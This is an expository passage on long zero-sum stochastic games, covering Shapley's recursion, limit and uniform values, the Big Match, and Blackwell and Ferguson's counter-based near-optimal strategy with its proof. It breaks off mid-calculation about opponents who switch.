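# Near-optimal strategies in long repeated and stochastic games: Blackwell and Ferguson, Kohlberg, and games with stopping

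## Long zero-sum games and what it means to play them almost optimally

In a zero-sum stochastic game, two players play in stages, and Player 2 loses whatever Player 1 gains. At each stage the game is in one of several states. Both players see the state and choose actions simultaneously. The state and the two actions determine the payoff of that stage and the probability of each possible next state. Each player therefore has to consider both the current payoff and how favorable the next state will be, and over a very long game these two aims can conflict.

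In some long zero-sum games, a player has no optimal strategy but, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, has a strategy that guarantees a payoff within $\varepsilon$ of the least upper bound on what any strategy can guarantee. A simpler example is someone who names a whole number $k$ and receives $1-1/k$. No choice is best, but any $k$ of at least $1/\varepsilon$ comes within $\varepsilon$ of 1. In 1968, David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson showed, for a small game called the Big Match, that near-optimal strategies can exist even where every simple kind of strategy is useless. Elon Kohlberg extended the result to a whole class of games in 1974. Their proofs rest on a few definitions, and most of the difficulty lies in how much a player knows about the length of the game before choosing a strategy.

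### The value of a single stage

A game with one stage is just a table of numbers, a matrix game. Player 1 picks a row and Player 2 a column, neither seeing the other's choice, and Player 2 pays Player 1 the entry where they meet. Renault (2021), in *Limit value in stochastic games*, gives this example:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2 | −1 |
| **Bottom** | −1 | 1 |

Both rows contain a −1, so Player 1 loses a point if Player 2 can foresee the row. Player 1 can do better by randomising. If Player 1 plays Top with probability $x$, the expected payoff is $2x-(1-x)=3x-1$ against Left and $-x+(1-x)=1-2x$ against Right. The smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, which happens at $x=2/5$ and gives a payoff of 1/5. The same calculation for Player 2 gives Left with probability 2/5, which holds Player 1 to 1/5 in either row. Since Player 1 can guarantee 1/5 and Player 2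 can prevent anything more, 1/5 is the value of the game. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, every finite table has a value in this sense, provided the players may use mixed actions, which are random choices among their actions.

A strategy secures an amount for Player 1 if the expected payoff is at least that amount whatever Player 2 does. An optimal strategy secures the value, and an ε-optimal strategy secures the value minus ε.

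### Shapley's recursion

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, let play move among finitely many such tables. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe this as the first general dynamic model of a game. In Shapley's version, every pair of actions carries some chance of ending the game. Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, explains that this keeps the expected total payoff finite even though no last stage is fixed. If the chance of ending is never below $s$ and no payoff is larger than $M$ in size, the expected total cannot exceed $M+(1-s)M+(1-s)^2M+\dots=M/s$.

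Later authors usually express the same idea with discounting. Play goes on forever, and stage $t$ has weight $\lambda(1-\lambda)^{t-1}$. The weights add up to one. Since $\lambda$ is the weight on the present stage, patient players have $\lambda$ near 0. The value of the game with these weights is the discounted value, $v_\lambda$.

To find it, suppose the players already knew what the game is worth from each state. Today's decision would then be a one-shot matrix game, in which each entry mixes today's payoff with the expected value of tomorrow's state:

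$$v_\lambda(k)=\mathrm{val}\Big(\lambda\, g(k,i,j)+(1-\lambda)\sum_{k'}q(k'\mid k,i,j)\,v_\lambda(k')\Big).$$

Here $k$ is the current state, $i$ and $j$ are the two actions, $g$ is the stage payoff and $q$ gives the probabilities of the next state. The equation has exactly one solution, even though $v_\lambda$ appears on both sides. Changing every entry of a table by at most $d$ changes its value by at most $d$, and the next state's values are multiplied by $1-\lambda$ in the table. Applying the right-hand side to two different guesses for $v_\lambda$ therefore shrinks the distance between them by at least a factor of $1-\lambda$, so repeating this from any guess converges to the same solution. The equation also gives each player an optimal strategy, which is to play an optimal mixed action of the current state's table at every stage.

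Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, and Laraki (2006), in *Jeux stochastiques*, both solve a small game that illustrates the recursion. An asterisk marks a payoff that Player 1 receives at that stage and at every later stage.

| | Player 2 continues | Player 2 stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 continues** | 0 | 1* |
| **Player 1 stops** | 1* | 0* |

Write $v$ for the discounted value. In the one-shot table the top-left entry becomes $(1-\lambda)v$ and the other three stay as they are. If Player 1 continues with probability $x$, the expected payoff is $x$ when Player 2 stops and $x(1-\lambda)v+1-x$ when Player 2 continues. At the optimum both equal $v$, so $x=v$ and $(1-\lambda)v^2-2v+1=0$, which gives

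$$v_\lambda=\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{\lambda}}.$$

The value is 2/3 when λ = 1/4 and 10/11 when λ = 1/100, and it tends to 1 as λ goes to 0. Player 1's optimal strategy is to continue with probability $1/(1+\sqrt\lambda)$, so Player 1 must know λ to play it.

### Before or after the length is known

Discounting is one way to model a long game. The other is to fix a number of stages $n$, tell it to both players, and pay the average over those stages. The value of that game is $v_n$, the $n$-stage value. It obeys a recursion of the same sort, with $n$ stages left standing in for tomorrow:

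$$(n+1)\,v_{n+1}(k)=\mathrm{val}\Big(g(k,i,j)+\sum_{k'}q(k'\mid k,i,j)\;n\,v_n(k')\Big).$$

In the stop-or-continue game, this gives $v_1=1/2$, $v_2=4/7$ and $v_3=21/34$. Truman Bewley and Kohlberg proved in 1976 that in every game with finitely many states and actions, $v_n$ as $n$ grows and $v_\lambda$ as λ goes to 0 converge to the same limit, called the limit value.

The limit value answers a question about players who learn the horizon first and choose a strategy second. For each $n$ they may pick a different strategy. The uniform value belongs to the opposite order: the player commits to one strategy, and the length comes afterwards. In symbols, with $\gamma_n(\sigma,\tau)$ for the expected average payoff over $n$ stages when Player 1 uses strategy σ and Player 2 uses τ, Player 1 can uniformly guarantee $v$ if

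$$\text{for every } \varepsilon>0 \text{ there are } \sigma \text{ and } N \text{ such that } \gamma_n(\sigma,\tau)\ge v-\varepsilon \text{ for all } n\ge N \text{ and all } \tau.$$

If Player 2 can likewise hold the payoff down to $v+\varepsilon$ in all long enough games, $v$ is the uniform value.

The stop-or-continue game has a uniform value of 1. Suppose Player 1 stops with probability ε at each stage, whatever the horizon. If Player 2 ever stops, Player 1 stops at the same stage with probability only ε, and otherwise receives 1 forever. If Player 2 never stops, Player 1 soon does, again with payoff 1. Player 1 waits fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ stages on average, so over $n$ stages this strategy secures at least $1-\varepsilon-1/(\varepsilon n)$. No strategy secures 1 itself in the long run. A strategy that never stops earns 0 if Player 2 never stops either, and one that might stop at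 a particular stage can lose if Player 2 also stops then. So this game already has very simple near-optimal strategies but no optimal one.

In a third approach, the limiting-average criterion, play never ends and Player 1 receives the expected lower limit (lim inf) of the running averages. The lower limit is used because the averages may oscillate forever without converging. Laraki points out that it is the most pessimistic of the usual long-run evaluations, so a guarantee under it also holds for the upper limit of the averages and for the corresponding limits of discounted payoffs. Mertens and Neyman (1982), in *Stochastic games have a value*, require an ε-optimal strategy to provide both the limiting-average guarantee and the uniform one.

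The definition above also fixes $N$ before τ, so the same waiting time has to work against every opponent. Mertens and Neyman mention an independent result by Monash in which $N$ may depend on τ, and they call it weaker for that reason. With only that kind of guarantee, a player knows that the average payoff will eventually reach the guaranteed level, but whatever horizon is fixed beforehand, some strategy τ could delay this beyond it.

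### Why a uniform value settles the other two

If a game has a uniform value $v$, then $v_n$ and $v_\lambda$ must both converge to it. For $v_n$ this is immediate, because each player has a strategy that works up to ε at every length from some $N$ onwards, which traps $v_n$ between $v-\varepsilon$ and $v+\varepsilon$. For $v_\lambda$ the link is an identity that Laraki states for any bounded stream of payoffs $z_1,z_2,\dots$:

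$$\lambda\sum_{t\ge 1}(1-\lambda)^{t-1}z_t=\sum_{T\ge 1}T\lambda^2(1-\lambda)^{T-1}\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}z_t\right).$$

The weights $T\lambda^2(1-\lambda)^{T-1}$ add up to one, so a discounted payoff is the expected payoff when a length $T$ is drawn with those probabilities and the player receives the average over the first $T$ stages. Short games are unlikely when λ is small. The chance of a length below $N$ is at most $\lambda^2N^2/2$, which is half a percent for $N=100$ and λ = 1/1000. A strategy that is good for every length from $N$ upwards is then nearly as good for the mixture, so $v_\lambda$ lies between nearly the same bounds as $v_n$. Ziliotto (2014), in *General limit value in zero-sum stochastic games*, uses the same rearrangement for any weights that decrease from stage to stage, so one uniformly good strategy is also good for all such weights if the first is small enough.

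The converse can fail. *Definable zero-sum stochastic games* (2013) notes that in some games $v_n$ and $v_\lambda$ converge to the same number but no uniform value exists. These games lie outside the finite model described here, for which Mertens and Neyman proved that the uniform value always exists.

### What a strategy may depend on

A stationary strategy uses a mixed action that depends only on the current state. A Markov strategy may also use the stage number, and a history-dependent strategy may use all past states and both players' past actions. Renault's two recursions show that the first two kinds are enough when the players know the horizon. In a discounted game, both players have stationary optimal strategies because the remaining game is the same each time a state recurs. In an $n$-stage game, they have Markov optimal strategies because only the current state and the number of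 stages left matter.

A strategy's performance is harder to calculate when it reacts to the opponent's past actions, because the opponent then partly determines the history it responds to. The usual tool is the submartingale, a random sequence whose expected next value, given the past, is at least its present value.

A gambler with 3 dollars bets one dollar at a time on coin tosses and goes home on reaching 0 or 10. An adversary who has seen everything so far picks the coin for each toss, but every coin must be fair or favour the gambler. Whichever coin the adversary picks, the gambler's expected fortune after the toss is at least the current fortune, so the fortune is a submartingale and its expected value at any later time is at least 3. Joseph Doob proved that a bounded submartingale converges with probability one. The fortune changes by a whole dollar at every toss until the gambler goes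 home, so it can converge only if the gambler eventually goes home, with either 0 or 10. Since the expected final fortune is at least 3, the gambler has at least a 3/10 chance of leaving with 10.

The bound holds against every adversary, and proving it doesn't require predicting what the adversary will do. Proofs about stochastic games replace the fortune with some quantity tied to the value of the game. The main task is to find a strategy that keeps this quantity a submartingale against every opponent.

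### Absorbing games and the Big Match

A state is absorbing if play never leaves it. An absorbing game is a stochastic game with only one non-absorbing state; Kohlberg called it a repeated game with absorbing states. After absorption the players face the same table forever, so, as Laraki explains, we can replace that table with a constant payoff equal to its value without loss of generality. The game then reduces to one table that gives, for each pair of actions, a payoff while play continues, a probability of absorption, and a payoff forever after if absorption occurs. The stop-or-continue game is an example.

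Dean Gillette introduced the most studied example in a 1957 paper, "Stochastic games with zero stop probabilities". Shapley's games had a chance of ending at every stage, which Gillette removed. Blackwell and Ferguson later described the rules in a story that Laraki repeats. Every day Player 2 chooses 0 or 1 and Player 1 tries to predict the choice, winning a point if right. This continues as long as Player 1 predicts 0. The first time Player 1 predicts 1, both players' choices that day are fixed for good, so Player 1 gets a point every day from then on if the prediction was right and nothing ever again if it was wrong.

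| | Player 2 chooses 0 | Player 2 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 predicts 0** | 1 | 0 |
| **Player 1 predicts 1** | 0* | 1* |

Five stages might go like this:

| Stage | Player 2 chooses | Player 1 predicts | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1, and absorption |
| 5 | 1 (bound) | 1 (bound) | 1 |

The average is 3/5. If Player 2 had chosen 0 at stage 4, the last two payoffs would have been 0 and the average 1/5. In a 100-stage match, that one choice decides whether Player 1 scores 98 points or 1. Always predicting 0 is not safe either, because Player 2 could choose 1 at every stage and Player 1 would score nothing.

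Other authors describe the game differently. In *The Big Match with a Clock and a Bit of Memory*, Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman (2018) have Player 1 hide one or two pebbles while Player 2 guesses the number, with a point won or lost at each stage. Using payoffs of 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0 changes only the game's value, from 1/2 to 0.

Player 2 can hold Player 1 to 1/2 simply by tossing a fair coin every day, because Player 1's expected payoff is then exactly 1/2 at every stage, whatever Player 1 does (Neyman 2026, *The Big Match under translation-invariant charges*). Player 1 can secure 1/2 when the horizon is known, so $v_n=v_\lambda=1/2$ for every $n$ and every λ, and the limit value is also 1/2.

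Blackwell and Ferguson showed in 1968 that, for each ε, Player 1 has a single strategy for the Big Match that averages at least $1/2-\varepsilon$ in every sufficiently long match, without knowing how long the match will be. Gillette had left this question open. The strategy cannot be Markov, because the most any Markov strategy can secure in all long matches is the worst possible payoff. Hansen and colleagues describe a tempting but mistaken argument that no other strategy can do better. Points already won or lost are sunk, so the best way to continue should not depend on them, and a Markov strategy should do as well as any other.

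## The Big Match when its length is known, and why those solutions fail when it is not

When both players know the length of the match, the sunk-cost argument is correct, and a short calculation backwards from the last stage gives the whole solution.

### A known number of stages

It is easier here to count total points than averages. With one stage left, Player 1 predicts 0 or 1 with equal probability and expects half a point. Now suppose that a match with $k-1$ stages left is worth $(k-1)/2$ points. With $k$ stages left, the players face this table of totals:

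| | Player 2 chooses 0 | Player 2 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 predicts 0** | $1+\frac{k-1}{2}$ | $\frac{k-1}{2}$ |
| **Player 1 predicts 1** | $0$ | $k$ |

If Player 1 predicts 1 with probability $p$, the expected total is $(1-p)\frac{k+1}{2}$ against 0 and $(1-p)\frac{k-1}{2}+pk$ against 1. The two differ by $(1-p)-pk$, which is zero when

$$p=\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

Both columns then give $\frac{k}{k+1}\cdot\frac{k+1}{2}=\frac{k}{2}$. Player 2 can keep Player 1's expected total from exceeding $k/2$ by tossing a fair coin, so by induction $v_n=1/2$ for every $n$. Laraki adds that Player 1 has no other optimal strategy.

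In a match of nine stages, Player 1 predicts 1 with probability 1/10 at the first stage, 1/9 at the second, and so on up to 1/2 at the last. This makes absorption equally likely at every stage. For example, play reaches the second stage with probability 9/10, so absorption happens there with probability 9/10 × 1/9 = 1/10. With the remaining probability of 1/10, Player 1 never predicts 1. Player 1 could therefore draw a number from 1 to 10 uniformly at random before the match and predict 1 at that stage, or never if the number is 10.

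We can check this version without induction. For any nine fixed choices by Player 2, we count the points that each stage $s$ contributes across the ten possible draws. If Player 2 chooses 0 at stage $s$, Player 1 gets a point from that stage under each of the $10-s$ later draws. If Player 2 chooses 1, Player 1 benefits only when the draw is exactly $s$, but then gets a point at each of the $10-s$ stages from $s$ to 9. Either way the stage contributes $10-s$ points. The total is $9+8+\dots+1=45$, so Player 1 expects $45/10=4.5$ points out of 9 whatever Player 2 does.

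### A known discount rate

The discounted match is the same calculation with a different table. Write $v$ for its value. Predicting 0 is worth $\lambda+(1-\lambda)v$ against 0 and $(1-\lambda)v$ against 1, while predicting 1 is worth 0 and 1. If Player 1 predicts 1 with probability $p$, the two columns are equal when

$$(1-p)\big(\lambda+(1-\lambda)v\big)=(1-p)(1-\lambda)v+p,$$

which simplifies to $(1-p)\lambda=p$, or

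$$p=\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

Putting this back into the left-hand side gives $(1+\lambda)v=\lambda+(1-\lambda)v$, so $v=1/2$ for every λ.

With λ = 0.01, Player 1 predicts 1 with probability 1/101 at every stage. In both solutions, Player 1 predicts 1 with probability $w/(1+w)$, where $w$ is the present stage's share of the total weight of the present and future stages. That share is λ in the discounted match and $1/k$ when $k$ stages are left, including the present one.

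### The same strategies at the wrong length

As λ goes to 0, so does $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, and the optimal strategy tends to one that never absorbs. Laraki points out that this limit strategy guarantees only 0, since Player 2 can choose 1 every day.

In each discounted match, the small probability of absorbing at each stage matters. With λ = 0.01, Player 1 has about a 63% chance of absorbing within the first 100 stages. A smaller λ makes absorption less likely at each stage but makes more stages count, so the overall threat to Player 2 stays about the same. In the limit strategy, the probability per stage is zero, so Player 1 never absorbs.

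Player 1 could instead stay away from the limit and predict 1 with probability 1/101 at every stage. Player 2 then always chooses 0. Player 1 scores about 100 points on average before absorption and nothing afterwards, which is about 0.01 per stage over 10,000 stages. Any other fixed positive probability fails in the same way, so every stationary strategy secures only 0. A small fixed probability was enough in the stop-or-continue game because Player 2 could punish a stop only by stopping at the same stage, whereas in the Big Match Player 2 can keep choosing 0 until Player 1 predicts 1.

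Planning for a fixed number of stages is no safer. If Player 1 plans for 9 stages and predicts 0 after that, Player 2 can choose 0 nine times and then 1 forever. Player 1 then expects only 4.5 points in total, even if the match lasts 999 stages. If Player 1 plans for 999 stages and the match ends after 9, Player 2 does best to choose 1 throughout, and Player 1 averages 0.005 points per stage.

The values $v_n$ and $v_\lambda$ are 1/2 in every case, so we cannot see this failure from them. Knowing the limit value is not enough to find a strategy for a match of unknown length.

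### Why every Markov strategy fails

A Markov strategy can change the probability of absorption from stage to stage, for instance by lowering it slowly. Player 1 has predicted 0 at every stage before absorption, so the strategy ignores only Player 2's past choices. Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze (2002) give a short proof that a Markov strategy still secures only 0 in *Optimality in different strategy classes in zero-sum stochastic games*.

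Let $a_t$ be the probability, judged before the match starts, that absorption happens at stage $t$. Under a Markov strategy Player 2 has no influence on these numbers. They add up to at most 1, so the chance of absorption after stage $N$, which is $a_{N+1}+a_{N+2}+\dots$, goes to 0 as $N$ grows. For any $\varepsilon>0$, Player 2 can therefore find an $N$ that makes this chance at most ε. Player 2 then chooses 0 up to stage $N$ and 1 at every later stage, which leaves three possibilities:

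- Absorption happens by stage $N$. Player 1 predicted 1 against a 0 and gets nothing from then on.
- Absorption happens after stage $N$. Player 1 wins forever, but the probability of this is at most ε.
- Absorption never happens. Player 1 predicts 0 against a 1 at every stage after $N$ and scores nothing there.

Over $T$ stages, Player 1's average is at most $N/T+\varepsilon$. The first term tends to 0 as $T$ grows, and $\varepsilon$ was arbitrary. To guarantee this bound, Player 2 has to know Player 1's strategy but doesn't have to watch the play.

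Suppose Player 1 absorbs at stage $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)$ if play gets that far. The chance of still being unabsorbed after $N$ stages is $1/(N+1)$, which tends to zero, so Player 1 eventually absorbs with probability 1. If Player 2 chooses 0 for the first 99 stages, Player 1 has a 99% chance of absorbing during them and losing for good. A more cautious Player 1, who absorbs with probability $1/(t+1)^2$ instead, has only a 50% chance of ever absorbing. Player 2 can then choose 0 for 49 stages and 1 at every stage after that. Player 1 has a 49% chance of absorbing during the first 49 stages and losing, a 1% chance of absorbing later and winning, and a 50% chance of predicting 0 forever and being wrong at every later stage.

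The switch is essential, because a Markov strategy can be optimal against a Player 2 who cannot switch. *Playing against a stationary opponent* (Grand-Clément and Vieille, 2025) considers a Player 2 who must choose 1 with the same probability $y$ at every stage. One optimal Markov strategy for Player 1 is then to toss a fair coin once, predicting 1 at the first stage on heads and 0 forever on tails. The expected payoff per stage is $y$ on heads and $1-y$ on tails, so the overall expected payoff is exactly 1/2 for every $y$ and every λ.

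That success depends on the details of the game, however. Grand-Clément and Vieille also give Player 2 a third choice, which pays 1/2 and prevents absorption at that stage, and then no Markov strategy is near-optimal even against stationary opponents. Suppose Player 2 makes the third choice with probability $q$ at each stage, and let $M$ be the number of times Player 1 would predict 1 in an endless match. The chance of escaping absorption is the expected value of $q^M$. If it is too high, Player 2 mixes the third choice with 1, and if it is too low, with 0. To secure 1/2 against both, Player 1 needs

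$$E[q^M]=\frac{1}{2-q}\quad\text{for every } q<1.$$

The number of heads before the first tail in a series of fair coin tosses has this property, so Player 1 can predict 1 until the first tail and 0 from then on. That number has mean 1 and variance 2. A Markov strategy cannot produce this distribution, because it decides independently at each stage, and a sum of independent yes-or-no events never has a variance greater than its mean. Grand-Clément and Vieille show that such a sum cannot come arbitrarily close to the required distribution either.

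In the original game, a strategy that keeps some record of the past can still fail. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (2025) proves that a strategy with a finite public memory, which Player 2 can see, also secures no more than ε in long matches.

### Why no strategy is exactly optimal

Even a strategy that uses the full history cannot guarantee Player 1 a full 1/2. Against any such strategy, Player 2 can begin by choosing 1 at every stage. If Player 1 would never predict 1 in response, Player 2 keeps doing so and Player 1 scores 0.

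Otherwise there is a first stage at which Player 1 predicts 1 with some positive probability $p$. Player 2 chooses 0 at that stage and tosses a fair coin at every stage afterwards. With probability $p$, Player 1 gets 0 from that stage on, and with probability $1-p$, the coin tosses give an expected payoff of 1/2 at each later stage. Player 1's expected long-run average payoff is therefore $(1-p)/2$, which is less than 1/2.

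The same trap does no damage when Player 1 knows the length. Suppose the first chance of absorption comes at stage 1 of a match with $T$ stages. Player 1 then expects one point at that stage with probability $1-p$, and half a point at each later stage with the same probability, for a total of

$$(1-p)\left(1+\frac{T-1}{2}\right)=(1-p)\,\frac{T+1}{2}.$$

This is at least $T/2$ as long as $p\le 1/(T+1)$, and the optimal strategy for $T$ stages uses exactly $1/(T+1)$. The point gained at stage 1 offsets the risk. That point matters less as the match gets longer, so no fixed positive $p$ is small enough for every $T$.

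The calculation also restricts near-optimal strategies. A strategy that secures $1/2-\varepsilon$ in the long run must give its first chance of absorption a probability of at most $2\varepsilon$. Yet if Player 2 chooses 1 forever, the strategy must eventually absorb with probability at least $1/2-\varepsilon$, because Player 1 can score no other way.

A general theorem of Flesch and colleagues gives a second proof that Player 1 has no optimal strategy in the Big Match. In any finite zero-sum stochastic game, a player who has an optimal strategy for the long-run average also has an optimal Markov strategy. Markov strategies secure only 0 in the Big Match, so none of them is optimal, and Player 1 therefore has no optimal strategy of any kind. The theorem does not extend to near-optimal strategies, and Flesch and colleagues use the Big Match as the counterexample.

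### Where the sunk-cost argument goes wrong

The argument is reliable when there is only one player. Renault recounts Blackwell's 1962 theorem that in a finite one-player problem, a single stationary strategy is optimal for all sufficiently small λ. The player can ignore the past because each state has a best way to continue.

In the Big Match of unknown length, Player 1 has no optimal way to continue, only strategies whose guarantees fall short of 1/2 by various small amounts. Suppose Player 1 ignores the past and restarts the same near-optimal strategy at every stage. Player 1 then repeats the first move of that strategy forever, which is a stationary strategy and guarantees only 0.

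Starting afresh makes Player 1 lose track of how much the rest of the match must provide. Suppose Player 1 wants a long-run average of 0.4 and absorbs today with probability 0.01. If Player 2 chooses 0, absorption brings nothing, so the rest of the match must secure an average of $0.4/0.99$, or about 0.404. If Player 2 chooses 1, absorption brings a payoff of 1 forever, so the rest of the match must secure only $0.39/0.99$, or about 0.394.

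A Markov strategy continues in the same way after either choice, so its continuation must secure the larger amount, 0.404. Each further chance of absorption raises this requirement, which can never exceed 1/2 because Player 2 can always choose by tossing a fair coin. Starting from 0.4, Player 1 must therefore keep the total chance of absorption over the whole match at or below 20%. But then Player 2 can hold the average to 0.2 by choosing 1 forever.

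A strategy that responds to Player 2's past choices can lower the requirement after each 1 and raise it after each 0. The points already scored still don't affect the long-run average, but Player 1 can use the choices behind them to judge how much risk to take now. Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy adjusts the probability of absorption in this way.

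## Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy for the Big Match

In Blackwell and Ferguson's 1968 paper, *The Big Match*, Player 1 keeps a whole-number counter that summarizes all of Player 2's past moves, and uses a simple formula to turn it into a probability of absorbing.

### The counter

Before the match, Player 1 picks a whole number $N$ and sets the counter $c$ to $N$. At every stage until absorption, Player 1 predicts 1 with probability

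$$\frac{1}{(c+1)^2}$$

and predicts 0 otherwise. Player 1 then adds 1 to the counter if Player 2 chose 0, and subtracts 1 if Player 2 chose 1. At any moment, the counter therefore equals $N$ plus the number of 0s so far minus the number of 1s. When $c=0$ the formula gives probability 1, so Player 1 absorbs for certain and the counter never falls below 0.

Suppose $N=9$ and Player 2 begins with 1, 1, 0. The counter goes from 9 to 8, then to 7, then back to 8. Player 1 absorbs with probability 1/100 at the first stage and, if play continues, with probability 1/81 at the second, 1/64 at the third and 1/81 at the fourth.

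Until absorption, Player 1 wins a point exactly when Player 2 chooses 0. A low counter means that Player 1 has scored badly because Player 2 has often chosen 1, and absorbing at any of those stages would have won Player 1 the match for good. As Renault puts it, Player 2 has been taking high risks. Player 1 increases those risks by absorbing with higher probability as the counter falls. If Player 2 switches back to 0, Player 1 collects points and the counter recovers. When the counter is high, Player 1 is doing well without absorbing and has little reason to risk it.

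The strategy works because Player 2 cannot keep Player 1's score down without giving something up, whatever the order of Player 2's choices. It does not depend on predicting Player 2's next choice. Player 2 may know the strategy and can switch at any moment, so a long run of 1s is no evidence that another 1 will follow.

### Two constant opponents

The table shows the strategy with $N=9$ against the two simplest opponents to check, one who always chooses 1 and one who always chooses 0. "Still playing" is the probability that Player 1 has not absorbed by the end of that stage.

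| Stage | Counter against 1s | Chance of absorbing | Still playing | Counter against 0s | Chance of absorbing | Still playing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1/100 | 0.990 | 9 | 1/100 | 0.990 |
| 2 | 8 | 1/81 | 0.978 | 10 | 1/121 | 0.982 |
| 5 | 5 | 1/36 | 0.917 | 13 | 1/196 | 0.964 |
| 9 | 1 | 1/4 | 0.550 | 17 | 1/324 | 0.950 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 18 | 1/361 | 0.947 |

Against constant 1s, Player 1 absorbs by stage 10, always with a win. The only points missed are those before then, about 7.8 on average, so Player 1 averages about 0.92 per stage over 100 stages.

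Against constant 0s, absorbing is a disaster, but the counter rises and the danger fades. At counter $c$, Player 1 continues with probability $\frac{c}{c+1}\cdot\frac{c+2}{c+1}$. When we multiply these probabilities over $m$ stages, nearly everything cancels, and the probability of still playing is

$$\frac{9}{10}\cdot\frac{m+10}{m+9}.$$

The probability that Player 1 has not yet absorbed falls towards 9/10 but never reaches it. Player 1 therefore absorbs with a loss with total probability 1/10 and otherwise wins a point at every stage, so the expected long-run average is 0.9. For a general starting value $N$, the total probability of absorbing with a loss is $1/(N+1)$.

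The square in the formula matters. If Player 1 absorbed with probability $1/(c+1)$ instead, the chance of not having absorbed after $m$ consecutive zeros, starting from $c = N$, would be $N/(N+m)$. This goes to 0 as $m$ grows, so Player 1 would lose with probability 1 against an opponent who always chose 0.

### The guarantee

Constant opponents are easy to beat, and a clever opponent can do better. Blackwell and Ferguson proved that no opponent can push Player 1's long-run average below

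$$\frac{N}{2(N+1)}=\frac12-\frac{1}{2(N+1)},$$

which is 0.45 for $N=9$.

We only need to prove this for opponents who fix all their choices in advance. Until absorption, Player 2 sees Player 1 predict 0 every time, so there is nothing to react to, and after absorption Player 2's choices make no difference. A strategy for Player 2 is therefore effectively a sequence of 0s and 1s, perhaps drawn at random, and a bound that holds for every sequence also holds for a random one.

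Renault and Laraki both present the proof using a score that is simpler than the points themselves. After $t$ stages, the score is

- 1 if Player 1 has absorbed with a win,
- 0 if Player 1 has absorbed with a loss,
- 1/2 if Player 1 has not absorbed yet.

The 1/2 stands for the value of the match still to come. The claim is that the expected score after $t$ stages is at least $\frac{N}{2(N+1)}$ for every sequence of choices, every $t$ and every $N$.

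After 0 stages the score is 1/2, which is more than $\frac{N}{2(N+1)}$ for every $N$. Now suppose that the claim holds after $t$ stages from every starting value, and consider $t+1$ stages from some $N\ge 1$. At the first stage, Player 1 absorbs with probability $\frac{1}{(N+1)^2}$ and continues with probability

$$1-\frac{1}{(N+1)^2}=\frac{N(N+2)}{(N+1)^2}.$$

If Player 1 continues, they follow the same strategy from the next stage on, with starting value $N+1$ after a 0 and $N-1$ after a 1, so the induction hypothesis applies to the remaining $t$ stages. The induction has to treat all starting values at once because the starting value changes.

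If Player 2 chooses 0 at the first stage, absorbing scores 0 and continuing leads to $N+1$. The expected score is at least

$$\frac{N(N+2)}{(N+1)^2}\cdot\frac{N+1}{2(N+2)}=\frac{N}{2(N+1)}.$$

If Player 2 chooses 1, absorbing scores 1 and continuing leads to $N-1$. The expected score is at least

$$\frac{1}{(N+1)^2}+\frac{N(N+2)}{(N+1)^2}\cdot\frac{N-1}{2N}=\frac{2+(N+2)(N-1)}{2(N+1)^2}=\frac{N(N+1)}{2(N+1)^2}=\frac{N}{2(N+1)}.$$

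The remaining case is $N=0$. Player 1 then absorbs at once and scores 0 or 1, so the claimed lower bound of 0 holds. This completes the induction.

Both of Player 2's choices lead to the same bound. Let the current guarantee be $\frac{c}{2(c+1)}$ while play continues, 1 after a win and 0 after a loss. Whatever Player 2 chooses, the expected next value of the guarantee equals its present value when $c\ge 1$ and is at least its present value when $c=0$. The guarantee is therefore a submartingale against every opponent.

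The counter also tracks how much Player 1 must secure from the rest of the match. With $N=9$, Player 1 needs 0.45 and absorbs with probability 0.01 at the first stage. The rest of the match must then yield at least $0.45/0.99$, or about 0.4545, after a 0, and $0.44/0.99$, or about 0.4444, after a 1. These are the guarantees at counters 10 and 8, respectively.

Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy guarantees 0.4 when $N=4$. Its total absorption probability is 100% if Player 2 always chooses 1, but 20% if Player 2 always chooses 0. A total of 20% is also the limit for a Markov strategy meant to guarantee 0.4.

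### Where the formula comes from

The proof confirms that $1/(c+1)^2$ works, but we can also derive the formula. Write $f(c)$ for the expected score that Player 1 can secure with the counter at $c$, and $p$ for the probability of absorbing there. If both of Player 2's choices are to give Player 1 exactly $f(c)$, then

$$f(c)=(1-p)\,f(c+1)\qquad\text{and}\qquad f(c)=p+(1-p)\,f(c-1).$$

The first equation gives $1-p=f(c)/f(c+1)$. Putting this into the second and rearranging gives

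$$f(c+1)\,\big(1-f(c)\big)=f(c)\,\big(1-f(c-1)\big).$$

So the product $f(c+1)(1-f(c))$ has the same value $K$ at every $c$. At counter 0, Player 1 absorbs for certain and can guarantee only 0, so $f(0)=0$. Every later value follows from $f(c+1)=K/(1-f(c))$.

If $K$ is less than 1/4, the values rise but level off below 1/2, at the smaller solution of $f(1-f)=K$. If $K$ is more than 1/4, that equation has no solution and the values eventually pass 1/2. This is impossible, because Player 2 can hold the expected score to 1/2 by tossing a fair coin. Only $K=1/4$ lets the guarantee approach 1/2 as the counter grows. The values are then

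$$0,\ \tfrac14,\ \tfrac13,\ \tfrac38,\ \tfrac25,\ \dots,\ \tfrac{c}{2(c+1)},\ \dots$$

and $p=1-f(c)/f(c+1)$ comes out as $1/(c+1)^2$.

### Opponents who switch

Suppose Player 2 tries the switch that defeats every Markov strategy against the counter with $N=9$, choosing 0 for 91 stages and 1 forever after. With probability 0.909, Player 1 does not absorb during the 0s and the counter climbs to 100. In that case, the counter falls once the 1s begin, the probability of absorbing rises again, and Player 1 absorbs with a permanent win no later than stage 192.

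A better plan for Player 2 is to choose 0 for $m$ stages and then toss a fair coin at every stage. Player 1 absorbs with a loss during the first $m$ stages with a probability that approaches 1/10 as $m$ grows. Otherwise, Player 1 expects exactly half a point at each later stage, whether or not absorption comes. The long-run average is

$$0.45\cdot\frac{m+10}{m+9},$$

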